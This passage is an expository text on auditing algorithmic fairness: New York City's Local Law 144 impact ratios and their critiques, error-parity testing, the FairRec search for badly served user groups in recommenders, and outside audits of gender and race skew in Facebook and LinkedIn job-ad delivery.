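DCWP did not explain the choice in either of its notices, listing the revised calculation only as one of the changes that followed public comments. According to Holistic AI, a company that sells bias audits, the change came after people raised concerns about averages at the public hearing. In its comment, posted with others on DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2022), the company warned that an average is uninformative when there are outliers or when scores cluster around two separate values.

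The median solves the problem of outliers. It also turns scores into something like selection rates, as if every employer accepted the top half of applicants. That probably appealed to DCWP, which based its other calculations on federal guidelines about selection rates.

But the median doesn't solve the problem of two clusters, as the example of the eight applicants shows. The New York Civil Liberties Union had already told DCWP that a tool might look fair at one cut-off and unfair at another, and it wanted employers to publish any difference between the audit's cut-off and their own. Holistic AI repeated its warning about two clusters, this time about the median, in a January 2023 comment listed on DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* (2023). DCWP kept the median calculation in the final rule that April.

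### The published critique

A month after that comment, four Holistic AI employees published a fuller argument in *Local Law 144* (Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, 2023). They note that a score allows many possible cut-offs, and that two groups have full parity only if, for every cut-off, the same share of each group scores at or above it. The median rule compares these shares at only one cut-off, and the ratio of averages doesn't compare them at all.

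In one of their examples, both groups have bell-shaped scores centred on 50, but B's scores are more spread out. Suppose the standard deviations are 6 for A and 14 for B. Both of the city's ratios are then 1. Yet with a cut-off of 70, about 8% of B would pass, compared with fewer than one in 2,000 of A. With a cut-off of 30, nearly all of A would pass, but only 92% of B. Which group is disadvantaged therefore depends on how selective the employer is.

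Filippi and colleagues propose two measures that cover every cut-off. Let R(p) be a group's impact ratio when the employer rejects a proportion p of all applicants. Then

AucDI = ∫ R(p) π(p) dp,

PfDI = ∫ 1[R(p) ≥ 0.8] π(p) dp,

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. The weight π(p) expresses how likely the employer is to reject that proportion, and the bracket in the second formula counts as 1 when the ratio is at least 0.8 and as 0 otherwise. AucDI is therefore the average impact ratio, and PfDI is the probability that the ratio passes the four-fifths rule. If every row of the table above is equally likely, group A has an AucDI of 0.55 and a PfDI of 0.25.

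Filippi and colleagues also tested real scores that a recruitment company gave them for 77,460 candidates. The scores came from ten models and ran from 0 to 100, and the company used a cut-off of 50. For each model, they compared the impact ratios at that cut-off with those at the median, separately for gender and ethnicity, which made 20 comparisons. In 16 of them, the choice of cut-off made no difference to which groups fell below 0.8.

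In three of the other four cases, the median rule failed to flag a group whose ratio was below 0.8 at the real cut-off. In one of these, the ratio for Black candidates barely changed, from 0.800 at the median to 0.786 at the cut-off. The other two involved candidates of two or more races, whose ratio fell from 0.85 at the median to 0.75 at the cut-off for one model and from 0.88 to 0.78 for another. In the fourth case, the median rule flagged a group that did well at the real cut-off.

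The ratio of averages performed worse. It never fell below 0.84 in these four cases, even for a model whose ratio for Black candidates was 0.70 at the real cut-off. The reverse happened in the example with eight applicants, where the average showed a gap that the median did not.

These results come from one company, whose cut-off was in the middle of the scale, where Filippi and colleagues expected the two methods to agree. The methods may disagree more for employers who interview only the top few percent. The proposed measures also have a weakness, because Filippi and colleagues weight all cut-offs equally, so one that rejects 10% of applicants counts as much as one that rejects 90%. They accept that realistic weights would improve the measures, and that an auditor who knows the employer's cut-off should use it.

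### The largest gap between two distributions

Another way to compare all the scores is to look for the cut-off where two groups' pass rates differ most. Let F(z) be the share of a group that scores z or less. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance between groups A and B is

K = max |F_A(z) − F_B(z)|, over all z.

For the eight applicants, K is 0.5. Half of B and none of A score above 62, and all of B and half of A score above 20, so the gap is 0.5 at both points.

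In *Fair Regression*, Agarwal, Dudík and Wu (2019) use full parity, which they call statistical parity, as a training constraint. They compare each group with the whole population, which gives half the distance between the groups when there are two of equal size. *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* (2021) compares the two groups directly and accepts a model if K is at most a chosen limit ε. With ε = 0, the groups must have identical score distributions.

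This measure would catch the problem with the eight applicants, but it could miss a serious one among the highest scorers. Suppose 2% of B and 0.5% of A score above 95. The gap at that cut-off is only 1.5 percentage points, which would pass almost any limit on K, yet an employer who interviews only those people selects B's members at four times the rate of A's. Comparing the rates as a ratio would reveal this. Fred Oswald of Rice University described the opposite problem in a comment to DCWP: selection rates of 76% and 95% pass the four-fifths rule, although they are 19 points apart.

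### Error parity

All the measures so far ignore whether the scores are right. Gursoy and Kakadiaris (2022), in *Error Parity Fairness*, compare the errors instead. They require the model's errors to have the same distribution in every group, where the error for one person is

r = ŷ − y,

with ŷ the prediction and y the recorded outcome. The tester can use another formula if it suits the problem better, such as the percentage error (ŷ − y)/y. Gursoy and Kakadiaris advise against dropping the sign in most cases, because a credit limit that is too high and one that is too low have different effects on a customer.

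The test has two stages. An Anderson-Darling test first checks whether the groups' errors could all have come from one distribution. It resembles a comparison of cumulative distributions but gives more weight to the extremes. If the groups differ, a permutation test identifies how by comparing the average, spread, lopsidedness (skewness) and number of extreme values (kurtosis) of their errors.

A permutation test estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the observed one:

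1. Calculate the difference between the two groups, for example in their average errors.
2. Shuffle the group labels at random, leaving the errors as they are, and calculate the difference again.
3. Repeat the shuffle many times.
4. Find the share of shuffles in which the difference was at least as large as the original one. This share is the p-value.

The same procedure works on scores if the tester uses ŷ in place of r. In the example with eight applicants, the average scores of A and B differ by 30.5 points. There are only 70 ways to divide eight people into two groups of four, so the tester can try them all, and 12 produce a difference of at least 30.5 points. The p-value is 12/70, or 17%, which is weak evidence that the tool treats the groups differently. Even the most extreme split of eight people would give a p-value of 2.9%. Gursoy and Kakadiaris use a limit of 1%, and two groups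 of equal size need at least ten people in total to get below it.

DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a list of official answers to common questions, states that the department has set no specific requirement for statistical significance, so New York's auditors don't have to test for it.

Gursoy and Kakadiaris tested their method on forecasts of weekly COVID-19 cases in US counties during 2021. They examined four models and an ensemble that combined forecasts from many teams, with at least 44,000 forecasts from each. They labelled 2,494 counties as White because their non-Hispanic white population share was above the national figure of just under 60%, and the other 648 as Non-White. They used percentage errors and shuffled the labels 100,000 times.

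All five sets of forecasts failed the Anderson-Darling test at the 1% level. The average error was significantly lower in White counties every time:

| Forecast | Average error, White counties | Average error, Non-White counties |
|---|---|---|
| Columbia University | −9% | −6% |
| Facebook | −30% | −16% |
| Johns Hopkins | 0% | 6% |
| University of Virginia | 0% | 3% |
| Ensemble | −10% | −6% |

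A lower average error doesn't always mean a worse forecast. The ensemble underestimated cases in both kinds of county, more so in White ones. The Johns Hopkins model was right on average in White counties and too high elsewhere. Gursoy and Kakadiaris also point out that an underestimate could leave a county with fewer medical resources or looser restrictions, so it is unclear which counties the errors harmed.

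For every model except Virginia's, the errors were also significantly more spread out in Non-White counties, though the difference was usually small. The ensemble's errors had a standard deviation of 36% in Non-White counties and 33% in White counties. None of the differences in kurtosis was significant, even where they looked large.

The p-values probably make the evidence look stronger than it is. Shuffling treats every forecast as independent, but the same counties appear week after week, and an outbreak in one affects its neighbours. Shuffling also assumes that the groups don't differ in any respect, so the test can report a difference in averages when the groups differ only in spread. *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* (2020) found this kind of failure in an earlier tool, FairTest. In simulations, FairTest's test for a correlation between a protected attribute and a model's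 errors raised false alarms far more often than it should have. The risk is greatest when the smaller group has the more variable errors, as the Non-White counties did here.

Gursoy and Kakadiaris also conclude that a system is fair if the Anderson-Darling test finds no significant difference. That conclusion is too strong, because the test can easily miss a real difference when the sample is small. A significant result also doesn't mean that the difference is large, and they acknowledge that their method doesn't measure how unfair a system is.

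Agarwal and colleagues propose a simpler requirement for errors, which they call bounded group loss. The average loss in each group, such as the average squared error, must stay below a set limit, but it may differ between groups. Making predictions worse for the group with the more accurate ones can achieve error parity, but it would not help a model meet this requirement.

### When equal scores and equal errors conflict

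Because a prediction is the recorded outcome plus an error, each group's averages must satisfy

average prediction = average recorded outcome + average error.

If a model has the same average error for two groups, its average predictions for them differ by exactly as much as their average recorded outcomes. The groups can therefore have both the same average score and the same average error only if their average recorded outcomes are equal.

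Suppose a hiring tool predicts the performance rating that a supervisor will give, and past ratings average 60 in group A and 70 in group B. If the tool is right on average for both groups, its scores will also average 60 and 70. To give both groups an average score of 65, it must overestimate group A's ratings by an average of five points and underestimate group B's by the same amount.

Which of the two is fairer depends on whether the ratings are fair. Suppose both groups really perform at 70, but supervisors mark A down by ten points. A tool that reproduces the ratings perfectly has no errors, so it passes the error parity test even though it repeats the supervisors' bias. A tool that predicts 70 for everyone is right about both groups' performance, but it fails the test because it appears to overestimate A by ten points. Comparing the groups' average scores would correctly fail the first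 tool and pass the second.

If the difference in performance is real, the comparison of scores is misleading instead. Parity, a company that audits models, gave DCWP the example of a vacancy where all the women who apply are highly qualified and none of the men are. An accurate tool would then have a low impact ratio for men because of who applied.

Gursoy and Kakadiaris say that their test needs outcomes that are available, reliable and unbiased, and that nobody can be certain of this in practice. Jiahao Chen, who runs an auditing consultancy, reminded DCWP that an employer never finds out how well a rejected applicant would have done the job. An auditor could therefore measure errors only for the people who were hired, and the tool being audited may have helped choose them. New York's method needs only scores and group labels, so an auditor can use it for every applicant who states their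 sex and race.

### Enforcement since 2023

DCWP began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023. The public can report suspected violations through the city's 311 service or the department's website. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023) lists two types of violation: failing to meet the requirements for using a tool, such as the audit, and failing to give the required notices. A low impact ratio is not a violation, and an employer may keep using the tool whatever the audit finds, unless doing so breaks another law. DCWP refers discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

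The law is hard to enforce partly because employers have a lot of say in whether it applies to them. It covers a score only if the employer relies on nothing else, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The New York Civil Liberties Union pointed out that if an employer gave two tools equal weight, neither would need an audit. An outsider who finds no audit on a company's website therefore can't tell whether the company has broken the law. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law's first months, identified employers' discretion as a lesson for other lawmakers. It also found that accessibility and usability problems limited the law's benefit to job seekers.

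In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of DCWP's enforcement of Local Law 144. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller judged enforcement "ineffective", citing problems with complaint handling and inaccurate reviews of employers' compliance. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the Comptroller also found that DCWP did little to look for violations on its own initiative, and that the department agreed to adopt most of the recommendations.

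Enforcement may now become stricter. The law firm WilmerHale's November alert, *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), describes a more aggressive DCWP with more money and staff under Sam Levine, who had then been commissioner for ten months. The alert covers the department's enforcement in general, including consumer protection. More inspections could lead more employers to publish audits, but under the current rule the employer with eight applicants would still report a ratio of 1.0.

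## FairRec and FairAS: searching for badly served groups of users

A hiring tool scores every applicant on one scale, so an auditor can compare groups by counting who scores high. Comparing groups is harder with a recommender system because it gives each user a different list. If a film site shows one user five horror films and another five musicals, both may be getting what they want, so different lists are not necessarily unfair. Some researchers still test language models as recommenders by changing what the user says about themselves and comparing the lists.

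There is also no correct list to compare with. On a site with thousands of films, a user might be happy with any of a huge number of five-film lists. As a limited ground truth, testers usually hide one film that the user is known to have chosen and check how high the recommender ranks it. This test penalises a list that leaves out the hidden film, even if the user would have enjoyed every film on it. Earlier recommendations may also have influenced which films the user chose.

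### Fairness to users and fairness to items

Recommendations affect both the people who receive them and the people whose work or products appear in them. *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* (2021) calls fairness to the first group user-side fairness and fairness to the second item-side fairness. On a job site, user-side fairness may require that a person's gender does not influence which jobs the site recommends, an issue that also arises with job adverts on Facebook. Item-side fairness means that each employer's vacancies get a reasonable share of job seekers' attention.

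Fairness to users and fairness to producers can conflict, as *A Survey on the Fairness of Recommender Systems* (2022) points out. A site that gives little-known sellers more space has to remove something else, which may be what the user wanted most. In experiments on two public datasets, Epinions and Gowalla, *CPFair* (2022) found that optimising for fairness to producers tended to harm fairness to users more than the reverse. Part of the reason may be that the user-side method compared active users with everyone else. Active users were only 5% of the total, so narrowing the gap between the two groups had little effect on which items got exposure.

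*FAIRREC* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2023) examines fairness to users. Its tool, FairRec, looks for the groups of users who get the best and the worst recommendations.

### Groups of real users

FairRec forms groups by combining attributes. The MovieLens film ratings record each user's gender, one of seven age bands and one of 21 occupations, which makes 2 × 7 × 21 = 294 groups. For each group, FairRec averages a measure M of how good the recommendations are. Unfairness is the largest difference between any two of these averages:

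UF = max |M(G) − M(H)|, over all pairs of groups G and H.

Guo and colleagues cite the search for the largest gap in emergency waiting times as a precedent for taking the maximum. But that search compared two versions of one invented patient, while FairRec compares averages over different real people. Using real people avoids impossible inputs, but the two groups may differ in many ways besides the attributes that define them. For example, one group may have rated more films, which makes its tastes easier to predict.

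### Five ways to judge a list

Three of FairRec's five measures base accuracy on the position of the hidden item. In the experiments, the recommender ranked this item with 49 random items the user had not interacted with, and the top five became the user's list.

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that the hidden item ranks above a randomly chosen other item. With 49 others, it equals (50 − r)/49, where r is the hidden item's rank. The reciprocal rank is 1/r, or zero if the item is not in the top five, and its average over users is the mean reciprocal rank (MRR). Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) is also higher for items near the top, but it falls more slowly as r increases. In its usual form, with one relevant item, it is 1/log₂(r + 1) if the item is in the list and zero otherwise.

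| Rank of the hidden item | AUC | Reciprocal rank | NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| 6 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

Which group is better off can depend on the measure used. Suppose the hidden items of four users in one group rank 1, 1, 1 and 40, and those of four users in another rank 3, 3, 4 and 5. The first group has the higher MRR, 0.75 against 0.28, because three of its items rank first. But it has the lower AUC, 0.80 against 0.94, because of the item ranked 40.

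A group's average can hide a badly served user. *Stairway to Fairness* (2025) and *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) both found that recommenders can be fair between groups but very unfair between individual users.

The NDCG formula in the FairRec paper mistakenly uses the model's predicted click probability instead of the item's true relevance. Each list is already sorted by that prediction, so every list would get a perfect score and every gap would be zero. The reported gaps are not zero, so the experiments must have used a different calculation. The reported NDCG gaps are about a third of the MRR gaps, which suggests that the program divided by the score of a list with five relevant items, although each user had only one. The highest possible score would then be 0.34 instead of 1.

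The fourth measure is diversity, defined as

URD = 1 − average similarity between two items in the list.

Similarity here is the number of features that two items share, divided by the number of distinct features they have in total. A romantic comedy and a comedy drama share one genre out of three, so their similarity is 1/3. Guo and colleagues include diversity because a recommender may keep showing people what they already like. But lower average diversity does not always mean worse service, because a group that watches only horror films may want a narrow list.

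The fifth measure accounts for the user's taste by subtracting the average popularity of the items in the user's history from the average popularity of the recommended items. An item's popularity is its share of the interactions in the training data. A large difference means, for example, that someone who likes obscure films keeps getting recommendations for blockbusters.

### Two swarms

FairRec represents each group as a point with one coordinate per attribute. Thirty-year-old male doctors might be (0, 30, 9), where 0 stands for male and 9 for doctor. FairRec uses one particle swarm to search for the group with the highest average and another to search for the group with the lowest.

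The search begins by placing particles where users are common. If 60% of users are men, about 60% of the particles start with the code for male. This matters because many combinations of attributes describe nobody. Each particle then moves by

step = random jolt + 2r₁(own best − position) + 2r₂(swarm's best − position),

where r₁ and r₂ are random numbers between 0 and 1. The second and third terms pull the particle towards the best group it has found so far and the best group its swarm has found. The jolt helps it escape from a group that is merely better than its neighbours. After each move, FairRec calculates the new group's average and stores it in a shared table, so neither swarm has to evaluate the same group twice. When the iterations run out, the highest and lowest averages in the table give the gap, and the developer can also read off other groups with low averages.

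Moving in steps makes sense for age, because 30-year-olds probably resemble 31-year-olds. It makes less sense for occupation or nationality, whose code numbers are arbitrary, so neighbouring codes don't indicate similar users. Guo and colleagues' changes to ordinary particle swarm optimisation helped most on the largest of their four datasets, raising the result by 103%, compared with 5% on MovieLens.

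### What FairRec found

Guo and colleagues used four public datasets:

| Dataset | Users | Attributes | Groups | Average users per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens (films) | 6,040 | gender, age, occupation | 294 | 21 |
| LFM360K (music) | 260,000 | gender, age, nationality | 53,058 | 5 |
| BlackFriday (shopping) | 5,889 | gender, age, occupation and three others | 8,820 | 0.7 |
| Amazon (electronics) | 175,878 | purchases, spending, highest price paid | 1,000 | 176 |

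The Amazon data contains no personal details, so its groups reflect how people shop, not protected attributes. BlackFriday has more groups than users, so at least 2,931 of its groups are empty.

On each dataset, Guo and colleagues trained four neural networks to predict whether a user will click on an item. The networks were DeepFM, DCN, FGCNN and Wide&Deep, which Google has used to recommend apps. They adapted Themis to check every group and find the exact largest gap. The largest gap FairRec found was about 95% as large on average, ranging from 92% to 97% across the four datasets. On LFM360K with Wide&Deep, FairRec took 2,121 seconds, while Themis took 16,276, or about four and a half hours. The difference was smaller on MovieLens, where FairRec took 87 seconds and Themis took 141 with the same model.

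Full enumeration is easier than these times suggest. The largest gap is the highest group average minus the lowest, so a tester can score every user once and average the scores by group in one pass through the users, however many groups there are. The version of Themis in the experiments probably went back to the user data for every group. At the settings Guo and colleagues recommend for large datasets, FairRec's two swarms together make 6% to 20% as many visits as there are groups, and on LFM360K FairRec took 13% of Themis's time, which is within that range. The search could still be worthwhile if scoring a user took a lot of computation, because it needs scores only for users in the groups it visits.

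Which model is fairest depends on the measure. The table shows the exact largest gaps on MovieLens:

| Model | AUC | MRR | Diversity | Popularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide&Deep | 0.254 | 0.482 | 0.179 | 0.060 |
| DeepFM | 0.234 | 0.623 | 0.177 | 0.062 |
| DCN | 0.251 | 0.519 | 0.153 | 0.064 |
| FGCNN | 0.266 | 0.587 | 0.135 | 0.065 |

DeepFM is the fairest of the four models by AUC and the least fair by MRR, although both metrics measure accuracy. FGCNN is the least fair by AUC and popularity but the fairest by diversity. Some of the differences are smaller than the error in FairRec's search. By FairRec's own figures, DCN is the fairest by AUC, with a gap of 0.231 against 0.234 for DeepFM.

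The diversity column doesn't support Guo and colleagues' conclusion that Wide&Deep gives users the least diverse recommendations, because a model that showed everyone five nearly identical films would have a diversity gap close to zero. Guo and colleagues also calculate correlations between the measures, but each correlation on a dataset is based on only four models.

### Fifty candidates instead of thousands

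A real film site chooses from its whole catalogue, not from 50 films. *Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems* (2023) warns that testing against random items severely overestimates accuracy, because they are easy to tell from the item the user chose. It gives a formula for the chance that an item with a known rank in the full catalogue makes the short list when it is ranked against only a random sample. By that formula, a film that the model ranks 100th of the 3,883 in MovieLens would reach the top five about 99% of the time against 49 random films, but a real site that lists five films from its full catalogue would leave it out.

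This can hide unfairness between groups. If the model usually ranks one group's hidden films fifth in the whole catalogue and another group's 100th, nearly all users in both groups will find their film in the test's top five, but only the first group would find it on the real site. According to *Towards Reliable Item Sampling for Recommendation Evaluation* (2022), results from sampled items can be inconsistent with the full ranking for common measures that cover only the top of a list, including NDCG, but not for AUC. The AUC gaps are therefore a better guide to the full ranking, though AUC gives little weight to the top few places that users see.

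### How much of the gap is chance

Each user contributes only one hidden item, so luck has a large effect on the average of a small group. Guo and colleagues left out the smallest groups. They give the limit as 0.001 "percent" of users, but it must be the fraction 0.001, or 0.1%, which is about six users on MovieLens and BlackFriday, 176 on Amazon and 260 on LFM360K. A limit of 0.001% would be 0.06 users on MovieLens, which excludes only empty groups, and 2.6 users on LFM360K. Among a large number of groups of three, some would almost certainly have all their hidden tracks in first place and others would have none in the top five, so the MRR gap would be close to 1. The exact gap for Wide&Deep is 0.20.

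Each remaining group contains at least a thousandth of the users, so a dataset can have at most 1,000 such groups. At least 52,058 of the 53,058 groups in LFM360K therefore do not affect the result.

With a limit of six users, chance can still produce large gaps between groups. Suppose a recommender serves every MovieLens user equally well, so that each has a 30% chance of finding the hidden film in first place, a 30% chance of finding it in third place and a 40% chance of not finding it in the list. The average reciprocal rank is then 0.40, with a standard deviation of 0.42 between users. For a group of 20, the average has a standard deviation of 0.42/√20, or about 0.093. Among 294 such groups, the highest and lowest averages will typically be about 5.7 of these smaller standard deviations apart, a gap of 0.53.

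Guo and colleagues report MRR gaps between 0.48 and 0.62 on MovieLens. The calculation is rough, because the 30% chances are invented and real groups vary in size, but it shows that a perfectly fair recommender could produce gaps of this size.

The experiments also included TestSGD, a tool that ignores groups below a chosen share of users and goes through the rest. Its results show what happens to the MRR gap for Wide&Deep as the minimum group size rises:

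| Smallest group allowed | MovieLens | LFM360K |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of users | 0.48 (6 users) | 0.20 (260 users) |
| 0.5% of users | 0.22 (30 users) | 0.17 (1,300 users) |
| 1% of users | 0.20 (60 users) | 0.14 (2,600 users) |

On MovieLens, the gap falls by 54% when the minimum group size rises from six users to 30. Chance variation in a group's average shrinks with the square root of the group's size, so averages for groups five times as large should vary about 55% less. The match is probably partly a coincidence. The gap would also shrink if the recommender really did serve some small groups badly, and these figures can't separate the two explanations.

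The result for LFM360K is much stronger. A reciprocal rank lies between 0 and 1, so its standard deviation can't exceed 0.5, and the average over 2,600 users has a standard deviation of at most 0.01. There can be no more than 100 groups of that size, so chance would typically produce a gap of no more than about 0.05. The observed gap is 0.14 and is almost the same for all four models, so all four did predict some large groups of listeners better than others, though the result doesn't show why.

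Guo and colleagues also argue that combining attributes reveals more serious unfairness, because the gap grows as they add attributes. For Wide&Deep on MovieLens, the AUC gap is 0.002 between men and women, 0.032 when they add age and 0.254 when they add occupation. But a group's average lies between the averages of its parts, so splitting groups further cannot reduce the largest gap unless the tester discards some of the parts. Splitting users at random would widen it too. On BlackFriday, the AUC gap fell from 0.297 to 0.247 when they added occupation as the sixth attribute, presumably because more groups then fell below the size limit.

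### Telling bad service from bad luck

Statisticians have studied this problem for other kinds of model. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six measures of differences between groups, including the one FairRec uses, the highest value minus the lowest. When they simulated 5,000 people split into up to 150 equal groups, all six measures overstated the true differences, and the error grew with the number of groups.

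For one of these measures, the variance between groups, they could calculate the error:

expected observed variance = true variance + average sampling variance.

The sampling variance is the square of the standard error of a group's average, so the tester can estimate it and subtract it from the observed variance. In the example of the equally served MovieLens users, the observed variance of about 0.0087 would all be sampling variance, so the corrected value would be close to zero.

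Confidence intervals need a further correction, because the bootstrap, a common method for computing them, draws new samples from the observed data and so adds a second layer of chance variation. In simulations with 100 equally accurate groups, ordinary 95% bootstrap intervals never contained the true variance of zero in 1,000 attempts. After Lum and colleagues corrected for both layers, the intervals contained it more than 99% of the time. They then tested a model that predicts income from census records. The uncorrected intervals indicated that the share of high earners whom the model correctly identified differed between races and between age groups. The corrected intervals were consistent with no difference.

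A corrected variance shows whether groups differ overall but doesn't identify the badly served ones. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, test one group at a time. They use a standard large-sample test when every combination of group and outcome has at least 30 people, and a Bayesian calculation otherwise. They also work out how large a group must be for any result to count as evidence. If a classifier rejects half of all people, a group of ten needs at least nine rejections before the test detects a disadvantage. If it rejects 90%, the test can't detect a disadvantage in a group of fewer than 35, even if every member is rejected.

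The method works on yes-or-no outcomes, so a tester could apply it to whether each user's hidden film reached the top five. If half of all users missed theirs, a MovieLens group of ten would need at least nine misses to be flagged at the 5% level. But testing 294 equally served groups one by one at that level would flag about 15 by chance.

Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, test many groups at once. They repeatedly resample the data and, after adjusting for group size, record the largest change from the original result in any group. They use these changes to set bounds wide enough to hold for all groups together. A second version, for flagging problems, limits the expected share of false flags. They applied it, with a limit of 10%, to 58 combinations of race, gender and age in the COMPAS data on reoffending. Their method accepts almost any performance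 measure that can be averaged over a group, so it should also work with reciprocal ranks.

A tester can check FairRec's statistic more simply with the permutation test described earlier for hiring scores, by recording the largest gap between any two groups after each shuffle.

### Repairing the worst groups, and finding the next-worst

Guo and colleagues used FairRec's results to improve the recommendations by re-ranking the lists of users in the 10% of groups that scored worst on a given measure. For Wide&Deep on MovieLens, this raised the MRR of these groups by 88%. For DeepFM, the largest MRR gap that FairRec could find fell from 0.58 to 0.40. Testing such a repair convincingly requires new hidden items, because groups that scored badly through bad luck will usually score better next time without any repair.

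Improving results for only the worst-served group may achieve little if the next group is served almost as badly. FairRec can list other groups with low averages, but only those its swarms visited. FairAS, a testing tool from 2025, searches for the next-worst groups as well as the worst.

A longer list of groups is more useful to a developer, but the tester also has to allow for chance when reading it. Even if a recommender served all 294 MovieLens groups equally well, their measured averages would vary by chance, and some ten groups would still rank lowest. To check the list, the tester can hide a different film for each user and repeat the search. Groups that the recommender serves badly should tend to stay near the bottom, while groups that scored low by chance should move back towards the average.

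## Facebook job adverts: testing a live recommender from outside

FairRec compares a recommender's results for thousands of users whose sex, age and occupation the tester knows. Nobody outside Meta can do this with the system that chooses adverts on Facebook, because Meta keeps the model, the user data and the logs private. Researchers have instead tested it by buying adverts, because Facebook gives every advertiser a summary of who saw each one.

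A tester with access to a loan model can change an applicant's sex and run the model again. Outsiders can't edit Facebook's user data, so they keep the target audience the same and change the advert.

### How an advert reaches a user

An advertiser writes the advert, sets a budget and picks an objective, such as getting as many clicks as possible. The advertiser also chooses an audience, for example all adults in one state. This step is called targeting. The budget rarely covers the whole audience, so in a second step, called delivery, Facebook decides which of these people see the advert.

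Whenever Facebook has a free slot on a user's page, it holds an auction among the adverts whose audience includes that user, usually bidding on the advertisers' behalf. It combines each bid with predictions of how likely the user is to respond and how good or relevant the advert is. The advert with the highest combined score, called total value, wins, so the highest bid doesn't always win.

Suppose an advert for a lumberjack job scores 30 for a man and 20 for a woman because the model predicts he is more likely to click. If the best rival advert scores 25 for both of them, only the man sees the job advert, so a moderate difference in predicted interest determines whether each person sees the vacancy at all.

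Early concern about discrimination focused on targeting. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica bought housing adverts that excluded users by "ethnic affinity", and in 2019 Facebook agreed to stop advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit adverts by age, gender or ZIP code. Those restrictions don't cover delivery, in which Facebook chooses who in the targeted audience sees an advert. They may even make delivery matter more, since a broader audience gives Facebook more people to choose from.

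### The first demonstration

Lambrecht and Tucker had found that adverts for careers in science and technology reached more men than women, and suggested that this was because other advertisers were bidding more to reach women. In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) tested that explanation, then checked whether Facebook's own predictions had an effect. They spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of adverts.

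The team first ran one advert with daily budgets from $1 to $50. Men made up over 55% of the people reached at the lowest budgets and under 45% at the highest, which fits the idea that women cost more to reach. Two adverts with different budgets can therefore reach different people even if Facebook treats their content identically. In later experiments, the team gave the adverts they compared the same budget and target audience and ran them at the same time, so that they faced the same competition.

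An advert's picture had a much larger effect than its text on who saw it. A bodybuilding advert reached an audience that was more than 75% men, and a cosmetics advert reached one that was more than 90% women. Most of this difference appeared only when the adverts included their images.

Users' reactions could have caused this, if men clicked on the bodybuilding picture and Facebook responded by showing it to more men. To check, Ali and colleagues made stereotypically masculine and feminine images about 98% transparent, so that people saw a white square but the file still contained the picture. They targeted the adverts at all US adults, and men made up roughly 60% of the people shown the invisible masculine images and roughly 45% of those shown the feminine ones. Users couldn't have reacted to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook's software was probably classifying the images and predicting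 who would like them.

The team then advertised 11 kinds of job, each with five different pictures. Adverts for lumber jobs reached audiences that were up to 90% male and 72% white. Audiences were up to 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs and up to 75% Black for taxi driver jobs. Most of the differences between pairs of jobs remained statistically significant after correcting for 55 comparisons.

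Facebook reports the region of the people who see an advert, but not their race. Ali and colleagues used North Carolina's public voter records to build an audience with only white voters from some regions and only Black voters from others, so a recipient's region indicated their race. About 10% of deliveries went to people outside these regions, whose race the team couldn't infer.

The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) accused Facebook of housing discrimination in 2019. Facebook had said that HUD had "no evidence" that the company's delivery system played a part, but the experiments supplied some. They still left Facebook a possible defence for job adverts. More men than women have worked in forestry, so an algorithm that looked only for qualified people might also send a lumberjack advert mostly to men.

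### Two similar jobs, two different workforces

US employment law allows employers to prefer applicants with qualifications the job really requires. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, therefore advertised pairs of jobs with similar requirements but at employers whose existing staff differ.

| Job | Employer with more men | Employer with more women |
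|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's: 98% of drivers are men | Instacart: over 50% of drivers are women |
| Software engineer | Nvidia: 19% of all staff are women | Netflix: 35% of technical staff are women |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive: women hold 17.9% of sales jobs at car dealers | Reeds Jewelers: women hold 62% of sales jobs at jewellers |

Someone who can deliver pizzas can probably deliver groceries too. If Facebook considers only qualifications, the Domino's and Instacart adverts should reach about the same mix of men and women. If its predictions reflect who usually takes an interest in each company, the Domino's advert should reach more men. Imana and colleagues ran each pair of adverts at the same time for the same audience, so the same users were online and the same rival advertisers were bidding for them.

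Let o be the share of women among the qualified users who are online, and let s₁ and s₂ be the shares of women among those who see each advert. Delivery that reflects only qualifications should give s₁ = o and s₂ = o. An outsider can't observe o, but it is the same for both adverts, so the test can check whether s₁ = s₂ instead. It uses the statistic

Z = (s₁ − s₂) / √(s(1 − s)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)),

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers who saw each advert and s is the share of women in both groups combined. A value above 1.96, or below −1.96, counts as significant at the 5% level.

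The researchers ran the same tests on LinkedIn, which reports where an advert's viewers are but not their gender. They again used North Carolina voter records, taking only men from half of the state's counties and only women from the other half. These are the counts from one of their LinkedIn audiences:

| Advert | Men | Women | Share of women | Z for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domino's | 241 | 233 | 49.2% | |
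| Instacart | 194 | 232 | 54.5% | 1.59 |
| Nvidia | 232 | 258 | 52.7% | |
| Netflix | 240 | 272 | 53.1% | 0.15 |
| Leith Automotive | 145 | 160 | 52.5% | |
| Reeds Jewelers | 192 | 166 | 46.4% | −1.56 |

None of the three gaps is significant, and the one for sales jobs runs against the stereotype.

### Facebook and LinkedIn compared

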